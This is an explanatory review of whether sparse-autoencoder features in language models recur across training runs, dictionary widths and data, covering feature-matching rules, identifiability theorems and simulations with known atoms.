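# Are interpretable features stable units across dictionaries, training data and resolutions?

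## What features and dictionaries are, and how features are matched

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks work internally. Researchers look for parts of a network that a person can understand one at a time, and try to use them to explain the behaviour of the whole network. Since 2023, a standard tool for finding such parts has been the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that rewrites the first network's internal state as a sum of a few "features" from a list of thousands or millions. Many features look like recognisable concepts. For example, one might be active on percent signs and another on adverbs of frequency such as "often".

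The list of features that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns changes from one training run to the next. If researchers change the random seed, make the list longer or train on other text, some features recur, some split or merge, and some appear only once. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compared SAEs for the language model Llama 3 8B that differed only in the random seed, and found that they shared just 30% of their features. It is unclear which features, if any, are units of the model and which are by-products of a single run. Answering this requires a definition of a feature and a rule for deciding when two features count as the same.

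### Activations as sums of directions

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called the token's activation at that layer. In GPT-2 small, the list has 768 numbers, so an activation can be treated as an arrow from the origin in a space of 768 dimensions.

Most neurons do not stand for a single thing, although researchers first hoped they would. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), an influential early SAE paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

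Work with SAEs starts from a different assumption, the linear representation hypothesis. It holds that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space, and that an activation is roughly a weighted sum of such directions:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $x$ is the activation, $b$ is a constant offset, $d_i$ is a direction of length 1, and $f_i(x)$ is how strongly concept $i$ is present, which is zero for most concepts on most inputs. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) illustrates this with the headline "Djokovic Overwhelms Nadal for the Wimbledon Title". Its representation would contain separate directions for tennis, each player, a championship match, an event in England and a decisive victory.

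There are far more concepts than dimensions, so the concepts' directions cannot all be at right angles to each other. Representing more concepts than a network has dimensions is called superposition. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) show how it can work with three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If only the first concept is active, with strength 1, projecting the activation onto the three directions gives 1, −1/2 and −1/2, and setting the negative values to zero recovers the correct strengths. If all three are equally active, they cancel and the activation is zero, the same as for an input containing none of the concepts. The scheme therefore depends on sparsity, meaning that few concepts are active at once.

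None of this establishes that a real network is built this way. Bricken and colleagues left open whether models are fundamentally composed of features or features are a convenient description after the fact.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes an activation and computes how active each feature is:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\, x + b_{\mathrm{enc}})$$

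The ReLU function sets negative values to zero. Each feature has its own row in $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$, which works as a template: the better the activation fits the template, the higher the value. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the active features:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\, f(x) + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

Column $i$ of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is the direction $d_i$ that feature $i$ adds. A feature has two parts, a rule for when it is active (the encoder row and its bias) and a direction (the decoder column). Some papers call this learned element a "latent" and use "feature" for a unit of the network itself, but that unit is better called a model concept to avoid confusion. The dictionary is the full set of features from one training run at one site in the network, and its width is the number of features. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on a layer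 of 512 neurons. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained dictionaries of up to 16 million features on GPT-4 in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024).

Training adjusts the weights to make a loss small. In the original recipe the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, the sum of all feature activations times a constant $\lambda$. Without it, the SAE could rebuild each activation from thousands of features at once, and no single feature would need to mean anything. Every decoder column is also usually held at length 1. Otherwise training could reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by halving all the feature activations and doubling all the decoder columns.

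The L1 penalty also makes the SAE underestimate feature strengths. Suppose there is one feature with true strength $a$, and the SAE gives it the value $z \ge 0$. The loss is $(a - z)^2 + \lambda z$, which is smallest at $z = a - \lambda/2$. So the SAE underestimates every active feature by $\lambda/2$, and sets any feature with a true strength below $\lambda/2$ to zero.

Gao and colleagues avoided this with the TopK SAE. It computes a value for every feature, keeps the $k$ largest, sets the rest to zero, and trains on reconstruction error alone. Researchers choose the number of active features directly, whereas with an L1 SAE they have to tune $\lambda$ by trial and error to get the sparsity they want. This makes dictionaries easier to compare. The drawback is that every token gets the same $k$, regardless of how much information it contains.

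Later variants change how the SAE chooses its active features. BatchTopK keeps the largest feature values across a whole batch of tokens, so each token has $k$ active features only on average. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each feature, and Gated SAEs compute whether a feature is active separately from how strongly it is active. Matryoshka SAEs train the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct the activation by itself, and do the same for successively larger parts that contain it. This keeps broad features in the early part.

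In wide dictionaries, many features stop firing during training. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of features went "dead" in this way when they took no countermeasures, and 7% did in their largest SAE when they took them. The percentage of a dictionary that researchers report as recurring therefore depends on whether they count dead features.

### Splitting, merging, absorption and canonical units

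A dictionary's width and sparsity together set its resolution, which is how finely it divides a model's activations into features. Researchers choose both settings, and their choices change which features they find.

Splitting occurs when a wider dictionary replaces one broad feature with several narrower ones. Bricken and colleagues found that a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, became three features in a larger SAE. Chanin and colleagues measured splitting in *A is for Absorption* (2024) by training a simple classifier to detect a property, such as "this word begins with L", from a single SAE feature, then from two, and so on. If accuracy jumps when the second feature is added, the dictionary has spread that property over two features.

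Merging does the opposite and combines several concepts into one feature. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, illustrate it with coloured shapes. A dictionary can represent three colours and three shapes with six features, and a blue square then activates two of them. A wider dictionary can instead have nine features, one per combination, so a blue square activates only one. Both dictionaries reconstruct the activation equally well, but the nine-feature dictionary has a lower loss. If "blue" and "square" are at right angles and each has strength 1, the L1 penalty is $2\lambda$ for the separate features and $\sqrt{2}\,\lambda$, about $1.41\lambda$, for a single feature pointing along their diagonal. In a TopK SAE, the merged feature takes up one of the $k$ places instead of two. A dictionary can therefore contain a "blue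 square" feature even when the network represents colour and shape separately.

Absorption occurs when a broad feature fails to fire on cases that a narrower feature has taken over. For example, a dictionary may have one feature for words that start with L and another for the token "lion". The "lion" feature can also come to carry the "starts with L" information, and the broad feature then doesn't fire on "lion". Someone who reads only the examples where the broad feature fires won't notice the missing cases.

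All three effects are evidence against an early hope that a large enough dictionary would list the network's true parts. Leask and colleagues made this hope precise by defining a set of units as canonical if it is unique (there is no other equally good set), complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). These requirements are separate. A small dictionary might contain only atomic features but miss most of what is there, while a large one might miss little but contain many composite features, such as "blue square".

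### Recurring is one thing, belonging to the model another

Whether a feature recurs when researchers train another dictionary is a separate question from whether it is a model concept, meaning something the network itself represents or uses. Comparing two dictionaries can show only whether a feature recurs, because the comparison does not involve the network. The SAE's training does not establish that a feature is a model concept either, because the usual loss does not measure what later layers do with an activation.

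Shi and colleagues sort claims about a feature into six levels. The lowest is that the activations carry some information about a concept. The second is that a given kind of decoder can read the concept's value accurately. The third is that the direction itself has been recovered, and recurrence across dictionaries is most relevant as evidence for this claim. The fourth is that the model behaves as before when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation. The fifth is that changing the feature changes behaviour by the claimed route. The sixth is that a feature-based account predicts the results of interventions it was not fitted to. Shi and colleagues warn that success at one level does not imply success at another.

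A feature could recur across runs without being a model concept. Two runs share their training text and their loss, so if the loss favours a blue-square feature in one run, it will favour it in the other. The runs may also share a starting point. *Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) examined the archetypal SAE, a variant whose directions must be averages of representative data points and which had a reputation for stability. All the archetypal SAE runs had started from the same dictionary, so the distance between them was zero before training began, and their agreement at the end was not evidence that separate runs converge.

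A feature that fails to recur can still pick out something specific. For example, one feature that Paulo and Belrose found in only one of two SAEs was active on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. That description scored 0.865 out of 1 on an automatic test, well above the average of 0.72 for SAEs of that size. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should routinely report recurrence, but they say it is no substitute for faithfulness to the model.

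### Rules for matching features

The order of features in a dictionary is arbitrary. Shuffling the features, while keeping each encoder row with its decoder column, doesn't change what the SAE computes. So feature 512 in one dictionary has no special relation to feature 512 in another, and comparing dictionaries requires a similarity score for any pair of features and a rule for forming pairs.

The usual score is the cosine of the angle between two decoder directions, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. The usual threshold is 0.7, an angle of about 46 degrees. This is much closer than chance, because nearly all directions in high dimensions are close to perpendicular. For random pairs in 768 dimensions, the cosine is typically around 0.04. Paulo and Belrose also found that the cosines of their matched pairs formed a high cluster and a low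 one, and they used 0.7 to separate them. Many later papers have kept this threshold, but it is a convention. Leask and colleagues used 0.7 for dictionaries of GPT-2 and 0.4 for dictionaries of Google's Gemma 2, after checking which features added new information to a smaller dictionary.

Cosines can also mislead when all activations share a large common offset, because directions close to the average activation then look alike. Brzozowski and Chung grouped the activations of Pythia-160M, a small language model, into clusters and compared the cluster centres. The mean cosine between centres was 0.362 before they subtracted the average activation and 0.002 after.

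The simplest matching method, best cosine, pairs each feature in dictionary A with the most similar feature in B and counts a match if their cosine similarity reaches the threshold. The matching is many-to-one, since several features in A may have the same partner. The method takes little compute and gives a separate result for each feature, which suits studies with many runs. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs and computed, for each feature in one of them, the share of the other 95 that contained a match. They called a feature stable if that share was at least 95% and unstable if it was at most 5%. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the same matching rule but mostly three seeds, so "stable" there means a match in both of the other dictionaries, which is much weaker evidence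 about any one feature.

Hungarian matching pairs features one-to-one so that their total similarity is as high as possible. The computing time grows with the cube of the dictionary width, and Song and colleagues report a few hours for 65,536 features. Because every feature must have a partner, those with no real counterpart are paired with whatever is left over. Applying a similarity threshold afterwards removes those pairs.

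Song and colleagues skip the threshold and report the mean. Their score, the Pairwise Dictionary Mean Correlation Coefficient (PW-MCC), for two dictionaries $A$ and $A'$ with $m$ features each, is

$$\text{PW-MCC}(A, A') = \frac{1}{m} \max_{\pi} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{|\langle a_i, a'_{\pi(i)} \rangle|}{\lVert a_i \rVert\, \lVert a'_{\pi(i)} \rVert}$$

where $\pi$ runs over all one-to-one pairings and the fraction is the absolute value of the cosine. A score of 1 means that the dictionaries have the same directions up to order, length and sign. Lower scores are harder to read, since a mean says little about the spread. A PW-MCC of 0.80 could come from a dictionary in which every pair has a cosine of 0.80, and then all the features pass a threshold of 0.7. It could equally come from three quarters of the pairs at 0.95 and one quarter at 0.35, and then 75% pass.

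The absolute value in PW-MCC is also questionable. It comes from fields where coefficients can be negative, which makes a direction and its opposite interchangeable. SAE feature activations are never negative, so two features that push the model's activation in opposite directions are different features, but PW-MCC would count them as a perfect match.

Paulo and Belrose used a stricter test. They matched features with the Hungarian algorithm twice, once on the decoder directions and once on the encoder rows, and counted a feature as shared only if it got the same partner both times, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each. The 30% share for Llama 3 8B is based on this test. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports this share alongside the best-cosine share and the mean best cosine, using absolute values of the cosines for all three.

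Peng and colleagues draw a line between every pair of features whose similarity is at least 0.7. A maximum matching is the largest set of these lines in which no feature occurs twice. An exclusive matching keeps a line only if neither of its features has a line to any other feature. Lowering the threshold adds lines, so the maximum matching can grow but never shrink, while the exclusive matching can shrink because a new line may give a matched feature a second candidate. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) instead counts mutual nearest neighbours, pairs in which each feature is the other's best match, at thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9.

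All of these methods compare weights. Another approach is to run both SAEs on the same text and correlate the features' activations. Peng and colleagues do this in a second analysis, using the Pearson correlation and the same threshold of 0.7. The result depends on the text, but it shows whether two features fire on the same inputs, which comparing decoder directions does not. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (Cao, Do and Thai, 2026) describes each feature by the whole collection of activations on which it fires, and measures the distance between two such collections.

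How much the firing matters is visible in a formula from Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*. Take what one feature adds to the activations across many inputs, and what its match adds. The squared difference between them, relative to the size of the first, is

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

where $c$ is the cosine of the decoder directions, $\rho$ the cosine of the two features' activations across inputs, and $r$ the ratio of their overall strengths. Two features with identical directions and equal strength but $\rho = 0.5$ have a difference of 1, as large as the contribution itself. The formula is also hard on the 0.7 threshold. A pair with $c = 0.7$ that fires in perfect agreement cannot get below $1 - 0.7^2 = 0.51$ at any strength, and Li's limit for a good match is 0.25. Working with image models, Li then removed features and their Hungarian partners in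 turn. The two removals had nearly the same effect on the model's output for 12% to 70% of the pairs, depending on the model, layer and width.

### Six answers from one pair of dictionaries

A small example in the plane shows how far the rules can diverge. Dictionary A has three features, with directions at 0, 20 and 90 degrees. Dictionary B has three at 10, 100 and 170 degrees. The cosines are:

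| | B: 10° | B: 100° | B: 170° |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: 0°** | 0.98 | −0.17 | −0.98 |
| **A: 20°** | 0.98 | 0.17 | −0.87 |
| **A: 90°** | 0.17 | 0.98 | 0.17 |

With a threshold of 0.7, the rules give these results:

| Rule | Pairs (A–B) | Matches |
|---|---|---|
| Best cosine, from A to B | 0–10, 20–10, 90–100 | 3 of 3 |
| Best cosine, from B to A | 10° and 100° find a partner, 170° does not | 2 of 3 |
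| Hungarian, signed cosine | 0–10, 20–100, 90–170 (mean 0.44) | 1 of 3 |
| Maximum matching | 90–100, and either 0–10 or 20–10 | 2 of 3 |
| Exclusive matching | 90–100 | 1 of 3 |
| Hungarian, absolute cosine | 0–170, 20–10, 90–100 (mean 0.98) | 3 of 3 |

Matching by best cosine finds a match for every feature in A, because the features at 0 and 20 degrees both match the one at 10 degrees in B. Starting from B, the same rule matches two of the three features, so the result also depends on the direction of the comparison.

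The signed Hungarian result leaves out the close pair 90–100 because the algorithm maximises the total similarity, not the number of pairs above 0.7. Keeping both 0–10 and 90–100 would force the remaining features, at 20 and 170 degrees, to pair up at −0.87, for a total of 1.10. The pairing in the table has a total of 1.33. Using absolute values makes the near-opposite directions at 0 and 170 degrees an almost perfect pair and raises the mean from 0.44 to 0.98, which is the PW-MCC of the two dictionaries.

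So the same six arrows support both "all features are shared" and "a third of features are shared". A percentage of shared features means little without knowing the score, the pairing rule, the threshold and the denominator. Peng and colleagues divide by the full dictionary width, including dead features, whereas *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* has a filter for "alive" features that drops any feature whose encoder and decoder directions have a cosine of 0.1 or less.

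Best cosine and Hungarian matching have agreed more closely on real dictionaries than in the example. Paulo and Belrose found that the Hungarian algorithm paired most features with their nearest neighbour, and that the proportion of shared features hardly changed when they used best cosine instead. When Gerasimov and colleagues replaced best cosine with Hungarian matching, the features matched by both methods made up 97.8% of those matched by either.

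Dimension probably explains much of this. In a plane, leftover features can point in nearly opposite directions, and the Hungarian algorithm will break up a good pair to avoid matching them. In hundreds of dimensions, leftover features are close to perpendicular, so breaking up a good pair gains little and the algorithm keeps it. However, these two checks compared dictionaries of equal width. When one dictionary is much wider, several narrow features may have the same broad feature as their best match, and a many-to-one rule could then find noticeably more good matches than a one-to-one rule.

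The choice between comparing directions and comparing activations matters more. Peng and colleagues took a dictionary of 4,096 features for a Gemini embedding model, which turns whole texts into vectors, and looked for features with a match in each of five wider dictionaries. They found matches in all five for 72.6% of the features when they compared decoder directions, and for 59.7% when they correlated activations. For a second embedding model, Nemotron, the figures were 69.4% and 66.4%.

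## Theory and simulations: when one correct dictionary exists

Two dictionaries can disagree either because many dictionaries fit the activations equally well or because there is a single correct dictionary and training misses it. Identifiability theorems give conditions that rule out the first possibility, so that the data and the training objective admit only one dictionary, up to reordering and rescaling. Most of these theorems take the linear representation hypothesis literally and assume that a fixed list of directions generated the activations. Peng and colleagues call these directions atoms, which helps distinguish them from the features that an SAE learns.

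### When a sparse code is unique

When there are more directions than dimensions, there are usually many ways to write the same activation. For example, suppose a plane has features at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, and an activation of length 1 lies at 30 degrees. The features at 0 and 90 degrees rebuild it exactly, with strengths 0.87 and 0.50. The features at 0 and 45 degrees also rebuild it exactly, with strengths 0.37 and 0.71. Both codes have two active features and no error, so the data give no reason to prefer either. If the outer directions stand for "blue" and "square", the middle one is the merged "blue square" feature, and a dictionary that contains all three is ambiguous.

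The ambiguity disappears if only one feature may be active, because no two of the three directions are parallel. The spark condition generalises this to $k$ active features. A dictionary satisfies it if two different codes with at most $k$ active features never produce the same activation. Equivalently, in any set of up to $2k$ features, no direction is a weighted sum of the others. This is impossible in $d$ dimensions once $2k$ exceeds $d$, so $k$ can be at most 384 in the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small. SAEs typically use well under 200 active features, so this limit doesn't rule the condition out.

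The spark condition makes the code unique when the dictionary is known. A 2015 theorem by Hillar and Sommer, which Song and colleagues adapt to TopK SAEs, covers the harder case in which the dictionary is unknown too. For width $m$ and sparsity $k$, there is a set of

$$N = k \binom{m}{k}^2$$

sparse codes that settles the matter. If two dictionaries both satisfy the spark condition and both rebuild the activations for these codes exactly, with $k$ active features each, then they are the same dictionary up to order and scale.

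$N$ is 940,800 for a toy dictionary with 16 features and 3 active, and more than $10^{161}$ for 4,096 features and 32 active. The theorem shows only that this many examples are enough, and fewer may be enough too. $N$ is so large because the proof relies on data that cover the possible combinations of features very thoroughly.

Song and colleagues list three conditions under which the theorem applies to a TopK SAE. First, exactly $k$ features must be active, which TopK enforces. Second, the reconstruction error must be close to zero on data that include the $N$ examples. Third, decoding any sparse code into an activation and then encoding that activation must return the original code. This third condition implies the spark condition, because if two different codes produced the same activation, the encoder would have to return both of them for one input, which it can't do.

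The TopK encoder in this proof keeps the $k$ largest values by magnitude and lets them be negative. Ordinary TopK SAEs allow only positive strengths, and they often learn pairs of features that point in nearly opposite directions. If strengths could be negative, an exactly opposite pair would break the spark condition even at $k = 1$, because +1 on one feature gives the same vector as −1 on the other.

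### Rivals of a different size

Hillar and Sommer compare dictionaries with the same width and sparsity. On a real network, nobody knows how many atoms there are or how many are active at once, so a useful theorem has to cover dictionaries that differ in both, as the first theorem of Peng and colleagues does. Suppose $M$ atoms generate every activation, with at most $K$ active at once and no negative strengths. Then any dictionary that rebuilds every activation exactly must sometimes use at least $K$ features at once. If it has fewer than $M$ features, it must sometimes use at least $2K$. If it has $M$ features and never uses more than $K$ at once, its features are the atoms themselves, in some order.

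The theorem assumes a stronger form of the spark condition, in which different codes must produce activations that differ by at least a fixed proportion of the difference between the codes. It also assumes that every set of $K$ atoms occurs together in the data, with strengths that vary freely enough to fill the $K$-dimensional space the atoms span.

The coloured-shapes example from Leask and colleagues shows what happens when data lack richness. Three colours and three shapes make 15 possible pairs of atoms, but each object has one colour and one shape, so only 9 pairs occur, and both atoms always have strength 1. Nine merged features could therefore represent every object with one active feature instead of two. If the data also contained objects with a faint colour and a distinct shape, a single "blue square" direction would not fit them.

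For dictionaries of equal size, the proof works by intersecting spaces. Any $K$ atoms span a $K$-dimensional space, and the rival dictionary must cover that space with $K$ of its own features, so both sets span the same space. Now take a second set of $K$ atoms that shares exactly one atom with the first. The two spaces intersect in a line along the shared atom. That line is also the direction of a feature shared by the rival dictionary's two corresponding sets. The atom and the feature therefore lie on the same line, and they point the same way because strengths can't be negative.

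A companion result puts a price on leaving atoms out. For almost every choice of atom directions in $d$ dimensions, an exact dictionary with $m < M$ features (and $m$ still larger than $d$) needs at least

$$1 + (d-1)\,\frac{M-m}{M}$$

active features on some inputs. In the 3,072 dimensions of the Gemini embedding model, a dictionary that was 10% too small would need more than 300. So if atoms exist, an SAE that is much too small has no good way to be exact, and the practical question is what it learns when it settles for an approximation.

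### The recovery principle

Peng and colleagues' answer is that an undersized dictionary learns the most common atoms. Let $p_i$ be the prevalence of atom $i$, meaning the share of inputs on which it is active. Rank the atoms from most to least common, and let the tail mass $T(m)$ be the summed prevalence of all atoms after the $m$-th. Their second theorem, the recovery principle, guarantees that a dictionary of width $m$ recovers every atom with

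$$p_i \ge C\,T(m)$$

where $C$ is a constant that does not depend on $m$ or on the number of atoms. To recover an atom means to have a feature that points in almost the same direction and fires on almost the same inputs.

The proof first bounds the error. One available dictionary consists of the $m$ most common atoms. Its errors occur only where rarer atoms are active, so its loss is at most $K\,T(m)$. The theorem assumes that the trained dictionary's loss is within a constant factor of the best possible, so that loss is also small compared with $p_i$ whenever $p_i$ is large compared with the tail mass. Most combinations that include atom $i$ must then have low error.

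The hard part is to show that a set of $K$ atoms that the dictionary reconstructs well corresponds to one set of $K$ learned features. In principle, the dictionary could use different features in different regions of the atoms' space. The strengthened spark condition limits this, because two nearby activations can't have very different codes. The proof therefore starts at a point where some feature is clearly active and takes a small ball around it in which that feature stays active. It repeats this step inside the ball with a second feature, and so on, until $K$ features are active throughout the last ball. Those features must span almost the same space as the atoms. The intersection argument from the first theorem then isolates a single feature for atom $i$.

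That last step requires every other atom to have at least some fixed chance of being inactive whenever atom $i$ is active, because two atoms that always occur together are impossible to separate. The theorem also assumes that exactly $K$ atoms are active on every input, that their strengths vary smoothly, and that the SAE uses the same $K$.

How much this guarantees depends on how quickly prevalence falls. Suppose the $r$-th most common atom has a prevalence proportional to $1/r^2$. The tail mass beyond $m$ is then roughly proportional to $1/m$, and the condition becomes

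$$\frac{1}{r^2} \ge \frac{C}{m}, \quad\text{so}\quad r \le \sqrt{m/C}.$$

If $C$ were 1, the theorem would guarantee the 64 most common atoms at a width of 4,096 and the 362 most common at a width of 131,072. Increasing the width 32-fold increases the number of guaranteed atoms less than sixfold. For a general exponent $\alpha > 1$, this number grows as $m^{1-1/\alpha}$.

With $K = 32$, the constants in the proof put $C$ above $10^{3000}$, so taken literally the theorem guarantees no atoms until the dictionary is wide enough to hold all of them. The theorem is useful for the order in which atoms appear and the rate of growth. The numbers 64 and 362 illustrate that rate and are not estimates for any SAE. Nearly 3,000 of the 4,096 Gemini features had a match in every wider dictionary, far more than the square root would give. Peng and colleagues think the bound is loose partly because it has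 to cover every dictionary with a low enough loss, including strange ones that training may never produce.

The exponent is a bigger concern than the constant. At $\alpha = 1$, the tail mass shrinks only with the logarithm of $m$, and the number of atoms guaranteed to be recovered hardly grows until the dictionary is almost as wide as the full list of atoms. Word frequencies follow a power law with an exponent close to 1. If the prevalence of concepts does too, the recovery principle still holds but guarantees the recovery of very few atoms.

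### Approximate uniqueness, and codes that differ anyway

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, replace the condition on all combinations of features with one on the combinations that occur. Take two random inputs and pool their active features into a set $S$. For any code $z$ that uses only features in $S$, the decoder must roughly preserve length:

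$$(1-\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2 \le \lVert D_S z\rVert^2 \le (1+\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2$$

Here $D_S$ contains the directions of the pooled features, and $\delta$ is small if these directions are nearly perpendicular. Suppose two SAEs satisfy this condition and have an error of at most $\varepsilon$ on essentially every input, and the inputs contain sufficiently varied combinations and strengths of features. Then the SAEs' dictionaries and codes agree up to order and sign, within margins that shrink to zero as $\varepsilon$ does.

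This is closer to practice than exact uniqueness, but the theorem doesn't give useful margins at the error levels of real SAEs. A TopK SAE that Nelson and colleagues trained on Pythia-160M had a mean squared error of 0.166 on activations scaled to length 1, so it lost about a sixth of the squared length.

They also prove that a stable dictionary does not guarantee stable codes. For example, two encoders could share the dictionary of three directions in the plane, rebuild the activation at 30 degrees perfectly and still disagree about which features are active. On Pythia-160M, the matched directions of two TopK SAEs had a mean cosine of 0.81, but on a typical input, the features active in both SAEs made up only 40% of those active in either. A researcher who labels inputs by their active features could therefore get quite different labels from two similar dictionaries.

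### What an L1 penalty prefers

The theorems above assume a limit on how many features are active. The original SAE recipe instead penalises their total strength (an L1 penalty), and even perfect training can then produce a dictionary that differs from the atoms. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derives conditions that any optimal dictionary must meet under this penalty, without assuming that atoms exist.

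Hierarchies fail these conditions. Suppose "dog" and "labrador" are perpendicular atoms, and both have strength 1 when the text is about a labrador. If a dictionary has one feature for each, tilting the "labrador" feature to the diagonal between the two atoms lets it reconstruct a labrador by itself. This lowers the L1 penalty, as the "blue square" feature did, while "dog" still represents other dogs. The tilted dictionary is better because it reconstructs the data equally well and, this time, needs no extra width. It is also a case of absorption, since "dog" no longer fires on labradors. Dorrell proves that, in general, an optimal dictionary never contains a feature that is active only when another one is, unless the two point in the same direction. Features that switch on and off independently don't cause this problem.

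A wider dictionary doesn't help either. When an input activates two features with different directions, replacing them with a single feature along the activation itself would lower the L1 penalty in the same way, if the dictionary has room for it. With unlimited width, the L1 penalty therefore favours a separate feature for every direction that occurs in the data, and splitting continues long after there are more features than atoms.

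Peng and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion. Their third theorem extends the recovery principle to hierarchies and predicts that a wide enough dictionary has features that fire like the parent and features that fire like each child. Both results can be right because the objectives differ. A fixed limit of $K$ active features doesn't penalize using two features instead of one, so merging has no advantage once the dictionary can hold all the atoms, unless the limit is lower than the number of atoms that are really active. Whether TopK SAEs should keep splitting therefore depends on whether $k$ is large enough, and the right $k$ for a language model is unknown.

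Dorrell also tested an L1-trained SAE for GPT-2 small. None of the roughly 14 million pairs among 3,700 features violated the pairwise condition on text like the SAE's training data, but some did on code and on French and German Wikipedia. The SAE therefore behaves like an optimal dictionary in this respect on familiar text, though this doesn't prove that it is one, because the conditions are necessary but not sufficient. The result does mean that the absence of a parent–child pair in such an SAE is poor evidence about the network, since the objective would have removed the pair anyway.

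### Simulations with known atoms

In a simulation, researchers choose the atoms, so they can measure directly whether an SAE finds them. Song and colleagues generated activations from random atoms, then used the mean cosine similarity after Hungarian matching to compare each dictionary with those atoms and with dictionaries trained from other seeds.

| SAE | Atoms | Width | Match with atoms | Match between runs |
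|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, matched width | 16 | 16 | 0.97 | similar |
| Standard L1, matched width | 16 | 16 | 0.63 | similar |
| TopK, excess width | 80 | 160 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| TopK, too little width | 800 | 80 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

The first row fits the theory well, since TopK had the right width and $k$ and found nearly the whole dictionary. The standard SAE's score of 0.63 is close to chance. Its activations had only 8 dimensions, and by a rough calculation two random sets of 16 directions in that space would score about 0.6. The comparison may also exaggerate the benefit of TopK. Song and colleagues drew the atoms' strengths from a normal distribution, so half were negative, and a standard SAE can't produce negative strengths. The TopK encoder in their proof can, and if the simulated one could too, part of the gap comes from the signs.

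When the SAEs had more features than there were atoms, they found the atoms but agreed less with each other. Song and colleagues attribute this to selection ambiguity, in which the SAE learns several near-copies of each atom and different runs produce different copies. The score for matching the atoms also averages only the best 80 of the 160 features, while the score for agreement between runs averages all 160. If 80 pairs had a cosine of 0.95 and the rest 0.59, the mean would be 0.77. Agreement between runs can therefore be low even when both dictionaries contain every atom.

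When an SAE has far fewer features than there are atoms, what it learns depends on how often the atoms occur. In another simulation, Song and colleagues divided 800 atoms into 10 groups of 80 with unequal frequencies and trained SAEs with 80 features. The number of features a group received grew roughly as its frequency to the power 1.34, so the most common group received about 36 features and the rarest fewer than 2. In a larger version with 400,000 atoms and 1,000 features, features that fired more often had closer matches in other runs. Both results agree with the recovery principle.

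Peng and colleagues simulated 4,096 atoms in 512 dimensions, with 8 active at a time. They trained TopK SAEs of several widths with $k = 8$ and looked for features whose activations had a match in every wider dictionary. With an exponent of $\alpha = 1.6$, between 94% and 96% of features had such a match, even at a stricter threshold of 0.8. This is far better than the theorem guarantees, since its formula $m^{1-1/\alpha}$ gives only 17 atoms for a width of 2,048. The result was weaker when $k$ was far too small.

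The most discouraging simulation is by Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*. The simulated data had 256 atoms in 64 dimensions, with at most about 8 active on average, and some atoms were children that appeared only with a parent. Plascencia trained 200 standard SAEs with an L1 penalty across ten settings, and counted an SAE as successful if every atom had its own feature with a cosine of at least 0.95. None succeeded, and in total they matched 215 of 51,200 atoms, or 0.4%. Yet their reconstruction error was roughly a thousandth of the signal or less.

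Plascencia doubled the number of training updates in the best setting of this width, but the median cosine between an atom and its closest feature rose only from 0.727 to 0.729. A further 3,300 SAEs, trained with the more usual small batches, covered all 165 planned settings. None achieved full recovery, although 1,100 of them could not have, because they had only 128 features. No SAE merged a parent with its child as theory predicts an optimal dictionary would.

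The number of active features explains much of this. In the first 200 SAEs, an input activated between 75 and 123 features on average, in a space of only 64 dimensions. That many features can reconstruct almost any activation, whatever their directions. The uniqueness theorems don't apply to such codes, so the failure doesn't contradict them. It shows that an SAE trained with an L1 penalty can fail to meet the theorems' conditions even when its loss looks excellent. The penalties were also weak, since the strongest would lower the strength of an isolated feature by 0.01, while the true strengths were between 1 and 2. Plascencia did not test TopK SAEs, which would have enforced the sparsity.

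Nelson and colleagues found that the encoder can also limit how well dictionaries agree. They simulated 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions, again with negative as well as positive strengths. Ordinary TopK dictionaries from different seeds had a mean matched cosine of 0.61, as expected, since they would need two features for each atom. Allowing negative strengths raised this to 0.94, and an encoder that refines its code over five steps, combined with a penalty on overlapping features, raised it to 0.999. On Pythia-160M, the same refined SAE had the lowest error of the four variants but also the lowest agreement, 0.80 against 0.81 for plain TopK. Either real activations are not structured like the simulated ones or, as Nelson and colleagues suspect, the refined SAE is harder to train.

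### Which assumptions researchers can check

| Assumption | Check on a real model |
|---|---|
| At most $k$ features are active | Yes. TopK enforces it, and it is easy to count for other SAEs |
| The reconstruction error is close to zero | Yes, and real SAEs usually fail |
| The encoder passes the round trip | Approximately, on a sample of codes |
| Different codes give clearly different activations | Only for combinations that occur |
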